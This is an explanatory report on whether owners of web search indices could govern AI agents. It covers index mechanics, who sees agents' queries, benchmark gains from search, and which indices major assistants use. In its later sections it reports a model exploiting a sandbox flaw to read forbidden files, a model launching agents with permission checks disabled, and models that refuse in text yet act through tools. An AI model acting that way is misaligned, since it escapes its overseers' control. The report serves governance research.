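# Control of web search indices as a tool for governing AI agents

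## How does an AI agent search the web?

A web index is a searchable database of copied web pages that a search engine uses to find and rank results. People have queried such indices since the 1990s, and AI agents now query them too. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as search, a browser or a code runner. It needs an index whenever the task requires information that the underlying model did not learn in training, such as last week's court ruling or the current price of a component.

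Most developers of agents do not build their own index. Urwin (2025), in *You've Heard About AI Search Engines*, quotes Or Lenchner, chief executive of the data firm Bright Data, as saying that companies making AI products would rather call someone else's search service than keep collecting and indexing everything themselves. Lenchner sells such a service, but his claim fits the economics, since copying the web and keeping the copy fresh is very expensive.

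Because AI agents depend on search indices, controlling the indices might be a way to govern the agents. An index owner, meaning a firm or body that crawls the web and runs its own index, could in principle monitor what agents look up, serve only customers whose identity it has checked, and cut off customers whose agents do harm. A government could require it to do so. Little published work addresses the idea directly, and whether it could succeed depends a good deal on which firm runs each part of a search and what each firm can see.

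### How a web index works

Google's search engine works in three stages, crawling, indexing and serving results, and many pages don't make it through all three. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them for an index. No central registry of web pages exists, so a crawler finds new addresses mainly by following links from pages it has already visited, though site owners can also submit lists. Google's crawler, Googlebot, uses an algorithm to choose which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to take from each, and it slows down when a site returns server errors. It also runs the JavaScript on each page in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites load their text that way and a crawler that didn't run it could miss the text. Googlebot does not crawl pages behind a login or pages whose owners have closed them to crawlers in robots.txt, a file of instructions that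 a site publishes for visiting programs.

In the next step, indexing, Google analyses the text, titles, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content, and picks the most representative page of each group to show in results. It also records signals such as the page's language, the country it concerns and how usable it is. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of web pages and other items. The textbook structure for such a database is an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word, so that software can find candidate pages for a query without reading the whole collection.

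When a query arrives, the engine finds the matching pages and ranks them. Google uses hundreds of factors for this, including the searcher's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. The engine answers from copies of pages that its crawler made earlier, without contacting the websites in the results.

### How a model calls a search tool

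A language model produces text and cannot open a network connection by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how it can act through other software. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each tool accepts. When the model outputs a structured request for a tool, ordinary software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the longer text and may request more tools, until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit. A search tool provides grounding, which means that the model's answer rests on retrieved text and not only on its training.

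Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives an example in which the company's model, Claude, looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model outputs a search request with the query "claude shannon birth date". The search returns the address and title of Shannon's Wikipedia page, a date for the page, and a block of encrypted content that Anthropic's servers can decrypt for the model. The model then answers with the date, April 30, 1916, and cites the page. The exchange used about 6,000 input tokens, including the search results. Tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text. Finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while research that compares several things can take ten or more.

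There are two common ways to run an AI agent's web searches. In the first, the developer runs them through a retrieval API, an interface through which software sends a query and gets back links, extracts or page text. The developer chooses the supplier, holds the account and handles every query. In the second, the model provider runs the searches on its own servers. Anthropic, for example, may run several searches within a single request before the developer receives anything. The developer only switches the tool on and reads the answer, along with a record of the searches.

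Developers cannot always read what a search returns. Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools* describes a service that feeds results from the company's Bing index to a customer's model. Developers can see the query and the citations, but Microsoft withholds the raw content.

### Searching an index and opening a page

An agent that already has a page's address can skip the index and request the page itself. AWS's *Web Search*, the manual for a tool from Amazon's cloud business, describes the two operations separately. Search takes a query and returns titles, addresses and short extracts from an index that Amazon maintains. Fetch takes one address and returns the text of that page. Both use copies that Amazon already holds, so an agent can read many pages with this tool without contacting any website.

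Other tools can fetch pages from the live web. OpenAI lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. It allows live access by default, but developers can restrict the tool to stored material. When a tool fetches a page live, the request goes to the website's server, much as a browser's would. The site can log the request, and Anthropic warns that publishers may keep any parameters in the address, the extra details that often follow a question mark. The index owner doesn't see the request unless it also operates the tool.

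An agent can sometimes bypass the owner of a search index by fetching a page directly from its address, but it usually gets that address from a search. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in a user's message or earlier search results. Otherwise, an attacker could trick the model into leaking private data by putting it in a made-up address. An agent with its own browser or code runner may not have this restriction. It can guess addresses, follow links from page to page, or use the search box on a site it knows.

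### The layers of supply

A web page's content can pass through several businesses before it reaches the person who reads an agent's answer. The website publishes the page, and a crawler copies it. The index owner, which normally runs the crawler, stores and ranks the copy. Some index owners sell outsiders access to their indexes. *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025), an advocacy paper from the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, objects to this practice and names Google, Microsoft and Brave as sellers.

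The next step may involve an intermediary, either a reseller or a search-results scraper. A reseller is a retrieval service whose results come wholly or partly from an index it does not own. A search-results scraper automatically collects a search engine's result pages and sells them without the engine's permission. The two can look identical to the developer who buys from them, since both accept a query and return a list of results. However, an index owner can cancel a reseller's contract but has no contract with a scraper.

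The next party after the intermediary is the model provider, which trains or hosts the language model. The agent developer then combines the model with tools and sells or deploys the resulting agent. The user is last and sets the task.

A single firm can operate at several of these layers. Amazon owns an index, runs the cloud service through which agents reach it, and hosts OpenAI models that query it. The number of search brands on sale is a poor guide to the number of underlying indices. *Search Hasn't Gotten Cheaper, but Agents Have Unbundled It* (2026) makes this point from a software team's experience of buying search for its own agents. It distinguishes services that pass through Google's rankings, services that index a narrower part of the web themselves, services that mainly clean and compress text for models, and cloud platforms. Its main argument is that crawling and ranking the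 whole web remain as hard as before, and that most newcomers have found ways not to do it. This is plausible, although the account comes from one team and relies in places on vendors' own figures.

### Thirty searches, and who sees them

Suppose an analyst asks a research agent to assess a company as a takeover target and then email an opening offer to the company's adviser. The agent makes 30 searches through a retrieval API that charges $5 per 1,000, the rate News/Media Alliance reported for one of Google's interfaces in August 2025. The searches cost 15 cents in total, not counting the model's own processing. At prices near this, the fee is far too small to deter anyone, so an index owner that wanted to restrain the agent would have to refuse it service.

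To refuse sensibly, it would have to know something about the agent. If the developer uses a hosted model and buys its searches through a reseller, the parties can ordinarily see the following:

| Party | The query | The customer's identity | The task | The final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | If the product displays it | Is the customer | Yes | Yes, if the agent reports it |
| Agent developer | Yes | Knows the user's account | Yes | Yes, its software sends the email |
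| Model provider | Yes | Knows the developer, often not the user | Yes, from the conversation | Sees the request to send the email |
| Reseller | Yes | Knows the developer | No | No |
| Index owner | Yes | Knows the reseller | No | No |
| Website | No | Sees a visiting machine, if the agent opens the page live | No | No |

The search queries an AI agent sends can leave out why the user wants the information. In an example Microsoft gives for its Copilot assistant, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a fictional firm called Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances and strategy. Copilot sends Bing two queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Neither mentions the acquisition, and a student writing an essay might type the same words.

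The index owner learns slightly more about who is searching when there is no reseller. If a developer buys Bing results for an agent directly from Microsoft, Bing receives the query, some settings and the customer's resource key, which Microsoft uses only for billing and rate limiting. Bing can therefore link the 30 searches to one paying account, but not to the analyst.

A large model provider that relays searches hides much more about its users from the search engine. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, OpenAI sends queries from those workspaces to Bing without IP addresses or user, account, device or session identifiers, though it may include an approximate location. A great many organisations therefore look like one customer to Bing. A model provider can also split a request among several search providers, so that each sees only part of it. In an example from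 OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send one search partner a general query about CCR8 drug development, and then send other providers a narrower one about a particular compound, CHS-114.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model outside its developer's control. If an agent's developer runs such a model on its own machines, no model provider sees the conversation. Only the agent's developer can then see everything the agent does, which is a problem if that developer is the source of the danger.

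The firm best placed to cut off an agent's search results generally cannot see what the agent is using them for, while firms further down the supply chain can. This gap is not technically necessary, since a reseller could attach a customer number to every query it forwards, and a model provider could attach a warning. Microsoft both stores Copilot's prompts and runs Bing, but it removes user and tenant identifiers from queries before they pass from Copilot to Bing. It does this to protect its customers' privacy, and any scheme that linked the prompts to the searches again would have to give up some of that privacy.

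### When control of a supply gives control over its users

Many firms have little power over the customers who rely on them. A supplier can steer its users only when four conditions all hold. These conditions come from general reasoning about supply rather than from any study of search, but each applies in a specific way to the agent with the takeover target.

1. The users need the supply. If the model could write a good assessment from its training and the analyst's own files, losing search would cost it little.
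2. The supplier can exclude them. An index owner can cancel a developer's key in a moment. It has a harder job keeping out a scraper that poses as an ordinary visitor to its public search page.
3. The supplier can tell users apart. Otherwise its choice is to serve everyone behind a given account or no one, and refusing one bad agent that searches through a large model provider would mean refusing all of that provider's other users too.
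4. Substitutes are poor. An agent that one index owner turns away may buy from another, go through a reseller, crawl a few hundred relevant pages itself, or open the target company's website and start reading.

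## How much do agents gain from search, and does it make them more dangerous?

An index owner can steer agents only if they need its index, and how much they need it varies widely by task. The agent in the takeover example needs search to find the target's latest accounts, which came out after its model's training ended, but not to email the adviser. The most direct evidence of how much search helps comes from experiments that ask one model the same questions with and without retrieval.

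### The same model with and without search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, ran a small experiment of this kind on Llama 3.2, an open-weight Meta model with only 3 billion parameters. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5 against reference documents. On questions about Wikipedia's content, a Wikipedia search tool raised the mean score from 2.15 to 2.95. On questions about the wider web, two agents that used DuckDuckGo scored 3.59 and 3.68, compared with 3.30 without search.

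Developers of leading models often publish two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions: one for reasoning alone and one with tools. The 2026 scores below are the developers' own. R&D World (2026) collected those for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the software company Vellum collected the rest. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two versions of one Anthropic model, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

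| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools add between 4 and 11 points, and they tend to add least to the models that do best unaided. Search probably accounts for only part of this gain. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of an online summary of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview's tools let it search the web and fetch pages, but also run code and condense its notes to keep working for up to 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it in such a source.

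The shrinking gain may mean that stronger models have less to look up. But the exam is a poor guide to tasks that depend on recent facts, because its answers don't change from month to month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety and capability assessment dated September 1, gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Better reasoning would not give them knowledge of later events.

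In 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a benchmark designed to require search. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. One asks for a 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent over three decades in law enforcement. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), OpenAI's team confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of the company's Deep Research agent could solve the questions. The low initial scores therefore partly reflect how the team chose the questions.

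Those low scores had risen by June 2026, when R&D World listed GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Mythos 5 at 88.0%, or 93.3% when several agents worked together. Some answers have leaked onto the web, but this seems to have inflated scores only slightly. After improving its check for unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the best single-agent score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

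### How much the quality of the index matters

An agent that loses access to a good index may still be able to use a worse one. BrowseComp can't show how much the agent's performance would then drop, because agents taking it search the live web through commercial services whose workings outsiders cannot see. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and changed only the retriever, the software that picks documents for a query. It kept 830 of the original questions. For each, human annotators verified a set of documents that together supported the answer, and the researchers added misleading documents on related subjects.

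The weaker retriever, BM25, matches the words in a query to the words in a document. The stronger one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, uses a neural network to match by meaning. With the stronger retriever, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 35.4% and GPT-5's from 55.9% to 70.1%. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures had come from not finding the evidence.

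Good retrieval helps agents a lot, but a stronger or more persistent agent can make up for much of its absence. GPT-5 with the poor retriever beat GPT-4.1 with the good one by 20 points. Chen and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. It scored 28.7% at high effort with the poor retriever, compared with 24.9% at low effort with the good one, though it made about 19 searches per question instead of 2. An index owner that refused to serve a capable agent therefore could not count on a rival's mediocre ranking to limit it.

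Every supporting document was in the collection, so the experiment tested how well the retrievers ranked documents but not whether an index contained the right ones, which matters for control. An agent restricted to an index that lacked the crucial page would fail however long it searched. The collection also depended on the large commercial indices for its coverage. The researchers found the supporting pages with the help of an OpenAI model that had web search, and the misleading ones in Google results bought through the firm SerpAPI.

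Small models get much less out of search. On the same benchmark, *CAFE* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that gave exactly the right answer to 4.4% of questions, and to 7.7% after training as a search agent. Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model, answered only 10.4% of questions correctly with the good retriever in Chen and colleagues' tests. It made fewer than one search per question on average, despite instructions to use the tool. When it received all the supporting documents, it answered 83.3% correctly, so it could use the evidence but mainly failed to look for it.

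Small models also start with less factual knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a strong link, among open-weight models, between size and accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. So the models that most need search are often the worst at using it. Someone running a small model privately could close much of the gap by finding the documents themselves and giving them to the model.

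### Restoring knowledge that training left out

Search could make an agent more dangerous by supplying knowledge that its model lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with several 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch after filtering out biology documents that could help someone develop a weapon. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The resulting models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

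The effect of the filtering was hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps of such training usually defeat existing safeguards. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text.

The filtered models could still answer questions well when they were given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested each model with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, stopped the filtered models from making use of the abstracts. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

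This doesn't test search, because the researchers chose a passage that contained the answer and wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading it. The result shows that a filtered model can use a dangerous fact when given one. Finding the right sources, combining many of them and carrying out laboratory work are separate abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also raise an objection to their own concern: a person who can give a model a search tool can use it directly, so the model adds little. That seems right for a fact stated in a single abstract, but it is less convincing when the answer is scattered over many pages, because an agent that makes 20 searches per question can do work that most people would abandon.

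*Deep Ignorance* describes the most favourable case for governing agents through search. No provider can watch a model that runs on its user's own machine, but if the model's training left out dangerous details, they have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a search index whose owner can refuse to supply them. For models that stay on a provider's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a small version of this control, in which the provider would open databases of sensitive knowledge only to trusted users. The owner of a general index would apply the same idea to everyone by removing dangerous pages from its results.

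Restricting search is much less effective against a model that already has dangerous knowledge. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Cutting off search would not remove whatever part of this ability comes from training. The company instead relies on safeguards in the general release and on vetting customers for the less restricted version.

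### Does search weaken refusals?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but there is evidence that models refuse less often when they can retrieve documents. In a paper first circulated as *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, Yu and colleagues compared five models as plain chatbots and as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. Four were open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On one set of harmful requests, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% as a chatbot and 68% when it could search Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% on the same set. Instructing the models to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering restored some of the lost refusals, but usually not all.

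For one of the models, retrieving a single Wikipedia document was enough to cause most of the drop in safety. Retrieving ten documents at each of four steps lowered safety only slightly more, and more accurate retrieval did not lower it further. With harmless prompts, the safety ratings of the answers did not change significantly.

The main cause may be the agent's instructions rather than the content it retrieves. Turning a chatbot into an agent adds instructions to search, fetch and summarise, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these may crowd out the safety training. Their figures give this some support. With the same model (Qwen2.5-3B) and search engine (DuckDuckGo), a web agent built in one software framework refused 55% of the harmful requests, while one built in another refused 82%.

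Two papers from 2026 suggest that an agent's set-up also affects whether it refuses unsafe requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* compared what models wrote with the tool calls they made across 2,304 prompts. Models would refuse an unsafe request in text and still carry it out through a tool, in some cases for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. *Tool Specifications Matter* measures a similar signal to find which part of an agent's context weakens it and, as its title suggests, focuses on the tool descriptions that developers give a model.

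Some agent systems make models less safe and others don't, and gains in ability don't fully explain the difference. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside agent systems built for scientific research. ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score on a difficult science test by 6 points and its rate of harmful compliance by 18 points. DrugAgent lowered the same model's science score by 34 points and raised harmful compliance by 70 points. STELLA improved science performance by 14 points with no change in harmful compliance.

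Most of these agents had tools other than search, so the findings apply to retrieval only by analogy. If they do apply, an index owner can do little about weakened refusals. Access to Wikipedia was enough to weaken them, so a search service that returned only reputable pages would probably do the same. Developers are better placed to fix the problem because they write the instructions and choose the tools.

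### Which tasks a search restriction could reach

Comparisons of agents with and without search are hard to find for coding, persuasion or work inside a computer system, so the classification below is based partly on reasoning about where each task's information comes from.

| Task | Where the needed information is | Need for a web index |
|---|---|---|
| Following recent events, prices or a person's movements | Pages newer than the model's training | High |
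| Finding obscure documents and connecting facts across them | Scattered pages | High |
| Answering expert questions | Mostly in the model | Low to moderate, and lower for stronger models |
| Writing or repairing code | The code itself and the model | Usually low, higher for new software |
| Persuading someone in conversation | The conversation and the model | Low, unless the agent researches the person first |
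| Acting inside a system already entered | The system's own files and responses | Low |

Restricting search could hinder harmful uses that depend on the first two kinds of task, such as compiling a profile of someone to defraud or stalk them, studying an organisation before an attack, or learning about software flaws disclosed since the model was trained. It could also hinder collecting obscure technical literature for a weapon, if the model doesn't already know what the literature contains.

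Control of a search index would mostly not prevent the other harms. A model that looks for flaws in a program works from the program itself. In Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. In a real campaign, an index owner would have little to withhold once the model had begun talking to its target.

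An agent can also misbehave within its own developer's systems without using a web index. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. It also found very rare cases in which the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off.

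Many harmful projects combine both kinds of task. An agent attacking a company may search for its staff, suppliers and software before it breaks in, and afterwards work only from the files it finds inside. An index owner would have to refuse service during the first stage, before the agent had saved what it needed. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when given the supporting documents, which suggests that an agent would lose little if the refusal came later.

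## Who owns the indices that assistants and agents use?

Google, Microsoft and Brave own the indices that most Western AI assistants search, and could refuse those searches. Every major American or European assistant appears to use at least one of these indices. The evidence for these links ranges from sworn testimony to an allegation in a lawsuit. Some of it is more than a year old, and suppliers change often.

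### The large general indices

Google handled 90% of searches worldwide in October 2025, according to figures from the analytics firm StatCounter cited by Kagi, a small subscription search engine that wants regulators to open Google's index. Microsoft's Bing had 4.3%, Russia's Yandex 1.8% and China's Baidu 0.7%. These shares cover people's use of search sites, not the queries that agents send through retrieval APIs.

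Index sizes are hard to compare because outsiders cannot check the owners' figures, and owners may differ in how they count duplicates and old copies. Google's figure, as noted earlier, is hundreds of billions of pages and other items. Brave's *The best web search APIs for AI in 2026* puts the company's index at over 40 billion pages. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale*, a June 2026 article about the company's search service for AI, says its crawler has to cope with trillions of pages but gives no count for the index.

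Some well-known search brands depend on Bing. Yahoo, the third-largest search provider in the United States, has taken its results from Bing for 15 years, according to testimony summarised in *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), a Department of Justice filing in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The filing also summarises testimony that DuckDuckGo gets its results from Microsoft. An agent that switched from Bing to DuckDuckGo would still depend largely on Microsoft.

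Two other large American firms run their own web crawlers. Amazon first built its crawler for its own products, including the Alexa+ voice assistant, and began selling search to outside developers in June 2026, according to *Search Hasn't Gotten Cheaper, but Agents Have Unbundled It*. Apple also maintains an index, though the number of sites in it is blacked out in the Justice Department's filing. Kagi lists Apple among its licensors but doesn't specify what data Apple provides.

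Kagi, an American company, also licenses results from Yandex. If US rules covered only index owners, American firms could therefore still buy results from at least one foreign index.

### Smaller indices and services that borrow

Mojeek, a British firm, runs a smaller general index and licenses it to Kagi. Kagi also has its own indices, which the software developer Bozdogan identifies in *Nine Search Backends, Nine Different Webs* as Teclis for web pages and TinyGem for news. They concentrate on non-commercial sites, so they supplement a general index but could not replace one.

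Several newer firms are building indices for AI. *Search Wars* (Cui, Li et al., 2025), a market survey from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes two. Exa uses 144 Nvidia H200 processors and puts the pages it crawls into a database that a neural network searches by meaning. Parallel adds millions of pages a day to its index and returns short extracts for models to read. Exa keeps its costs down by concentrating on sites dense with information, such as GitHub and Wikipedia, which makes it useful for technical research but weaker on everyday questions.

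According to Bozdogan, You.com has a general index, smaller than Google's or Bing's, and specialised ones for subjects such as news, health and law. Bozdogan also reports that Perplexity, which answers users' questions and sells search to developers, has its own crawler and claims to index hundreds of billions of pages. That would make its index similar in size to Google's, but Perplexity has also relied on outside suppliers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well its index would work alone.

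Tavily, a popular retrieval service for agents, is harder to classify. Cui and colleagues say it crawls the web periodically and uses a model to predict which pages need another visit. Brave, a competitor, describes Tavily as an aggregator that combines its own crawling with other companies' data. If Brave is right, Tavily is partly a reseller, and an index owner could cut off some of its results but not all.

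Other services have no general index. Serper and SerpApi collect Google's results, and Firecrawl, according to Brave, relies entirely on scraping. Brave also says that many other search APIs use its index in the background, but doesn't name them. Cui and colleagues found that some providers use external indices. A developer who uses two retrieval APIs as a precaution may therefore still depend on a single index.

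### OpenAI's refusal by Google, and its own index

ChatGPT's suppliers matter more than any other assistant's because so many people use it. In March 2025, Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, according to the remedies ruling in the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). That was more than twice the combined total for Meta AI, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Only some of those queries trigger a web search, and the market has changed since.

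OpenAI began using other companies' search results in ChatGPT in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that an OpenAI vice president had named Bing as one of several suppliers, without identifying the rest. By then OpenAI had also asked Google for access to its search API. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified about the request at the remedies trial in April 2025. OpenAI was having problems with a search provider that Turley did not name when it approached Google in July 2024, and Google declined in August, saying the arrangement would involve too many competitors (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial*, 2025).

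Google did agree to provide a search API to Meta, whose assistant also competes with Gemini, according to the findings of fact that accompany Mehta's ruling (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). An index owner can evidently choose between customers when it negotiates with each directly. Google used this power to protect its business, but could also use it for safety.

OpenAI was already building its own index and aimed to answer 80% of queries from it. A trial exhibit from the US Department of Justice quotes Turley as saying "we haven't even gotten to the 80 percent yet". Turley also thought that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries, the rare and specific ones that are hardest for a new index to answer. MLex reported that Turley expected an outside search API to remain critical in the near and medium term.

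The best public evidence on the current state of OpenAI's index is Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index*. Rudzki works for Peec AI, a company that helps businesses track how they appear in AI answers. Between May 21 and July 21, 2026, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers labeled each result with its source. The labels were Labrador, Bright, Oxylabs and SERP (a common abbreviation for "search engine results page"). Rudzki identifies Labrador as OpenAI's own index and the other three as outside scraping services. Bright is very probably Bright Data, whose chief executive argued that AI companies would rather buy search than build it.

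Labrador seems to be a family of indices, with separate ones for the general web, news, PDFs, local businesses, shopping and several professional subjects. In mid-August, 8% of chats were part of an experiment that, judging by its name, prioritized the index over scraped results. Rudzki also found that OpenAI was advertising for engineers to build indexing systems. A colleague put up a test website with a billion pages, and by early September OpenAI's crawler had visited 6 million of them.

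This is good evidence that OpenAI has a working index, although the company has not confirmed what Labrador is. It doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's searches the index answers, so we can't tell whether OpenAI has reached its 80% target. OpenAI also still buys from Microsoft. In June 2026 Microsoft launched Web IQ, a search service for agents that Search Engine Land reports is powered by Bing's index, and Microsoft said the same infrastructure already served ChatGPT.

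Google's results also seem to reach ChatGPT. Another of Rudzki's colleagues asked ChatGPT on certain days about a website that normally got no visitors from search, and Google's statistics for the site rose on those days. The test covered only one website, but together with the labels it suggests that OpenAI uses scrapers to get some of what Google declined to sell it.

OpenAI would not be the only company to do this. A Perplexity executive testified in 2025 that the company relied on third parties that pull ranked results from search engines, including Google. Kagi openly buys results from similar services but says it would prefer a licence. Google's refusals made its results less convenient to get, and perhaps less reliable, but firms that wanted them could still get them.

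### Which index is behind each assistant

Google and Microsoft supply their own assistants with search results from their own indices. The Gemini app searches Google's index through an internal system called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Google Search and so returns results faster but at lower quality. Outside customers can also ground models on Google's search results through its cloud service, but they receive information from the results rather than the ranked results. Gemini also has access to parts of Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, that those customers don't. Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing for some of its queries.

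Claude appears to use Brave's index. The main evidence is Anthropic's list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf. Anthropic added Brave Search to the list in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, then tested the connection by asking Claude to search for pelican facts. The ten pages Claude cited exactly matched Brave's results for the same search. Copies of the list from two tracking sites, StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026) and ConductAtlas (2026), still included Brave in June and July 2026.

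Both copies also list TurboPuffer under web search, for every product except Claude for Government. TurboPuffer sells a search database that customers fill with their own documents, so Anthropic may now store and search some web pages itself, but the entry doesn't specify what the database contains.

In November 2026, the New York Times sued Brave, accusing it of copying and reselling articles. *New York Times sues Brave over alleged content scraping* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the newspaper named Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave customers and put Brave's index at more than 30 billion pages. These are allegations, but Anthropic's list supports the claim about Anthropic, and Brave has advertised Mistral and Cohere as users of its API. The lawsuit is the only evidence linking Brave to xAI's Grok, which also searches posts on the social network X.

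Chinese assistants are much less well documented. Baidu runs both a search engine and the Ernie assistant. Tencent, which makes the Yuanbao assistant, owns the search engine Sogou, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, runs a search service in its news app Toutiao. Each assistant probably uses its owner's search technology, but common ownership doesn't prove this, and any of the companies could also buy from others. DeepSeek has no public search engine, so even this guess isn't possible for its chatbot. The US court described the company's models and rapid growth, but not where its chatbot gets search results.

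The table grades the evidence for each assistant. An inference is a conclusion that someone outside the company has drawn from indirect signs.

| Assistant | Index or supplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Bing | Company statement by Microsoft, 2026 |
| | OpenAI's own index | Court testimony, 2025; inference about its current state |
| | Google, through scrapers | Inference, 2026 |
| Claude | Brave | Subprocessor list, 2026; complaint |
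| | Possibly Anthropic's own store of pages | Inference from the subprocessor list |
| Gemini | Google | Court testimony, 2025 |
| Copilot | Bing | Court testimony, 2025; company statement, 2026 |
| Perplexity | Its own index | Company claim, reported by Bozdogan |
| | Google, through third parties | Court testimony, 2025 |
| | Brave | Complaint, 2026 |
| Mistral | Brave | Company statement by Brave; complaint, 2026 |
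| Grok | Brave | Complaint, 2026 |
| | Posts on X | Company documentation |
| Meta AI | Google | Court finding, 2025 |
| Ernie | Probably Baidu | Inference from ownership |
| Yuanbao | Probably Tencent's own search | Inference from ownership |
| Doubao | Probably ByteDance's own search | Inference from ownership |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | None |

The list of Google's customers is probably incomplete. According to MLex, Google's vice president of search testified that the company had agreements to route search queries for its ten biggest customers, whose names the court kept confidential. The testimony came during questions about AI firms that rely on Google for their chatbots' answers.

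### Why there are so few indices

Building a web index costs a lot, though estimates depend on what the builder is trying to match. Kagi says that Microsoft spent roughly $100 billion on Bing over 20 years and still has a single-digit share of searches. Kagi has an interest in making the task look hopeless, and its figure presumably covers much besides the index. Brave has raised only about $250 million, according to the private-market trackers that Abu-Fadel cites, and that money also had to support a browser. So a firm can spend far less than Microsoft has spent trying to compete with Google and still build an index good enough for Anthropic to buy.

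Much of the difficulty of building a search index comes from rare queries. At the Google antitrust trial, Google's rivals described an "80-20 problem" in ordinary search. A well-funded company can build an index that answers 80% of queries in the short to medium term, but the remaining 20% require obscure pages that a new crawler may never find. The problem may be worse for agents, since people often give them research tasks precisely because the answers are hard to find.

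Data about users' behaviour helps an established search engine find and rank pages. The engine uses people's searches and clicks to judge which sites are popular, how often to revisit them, and which pages to keep in the most frequently refreshed parts of its index. A newcomer has fewer users, so it has to guess more. DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, testified that only Google had crawled enough of the web to know what is spam and what belongs in an index. OpenAI's crawler visited 6 million pages of a website that existed only as a test, which may be an example of this difficulty, although a company with enough money might choose to crawl first and filter later.

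Because Google is popular, it also receives information that it doesn't have to crawl for. Businesses have more reason to send their opening hours to Google than to a smaller engine, since most of their customers search there. In 2019, half of the new places on Google Maps came from users.

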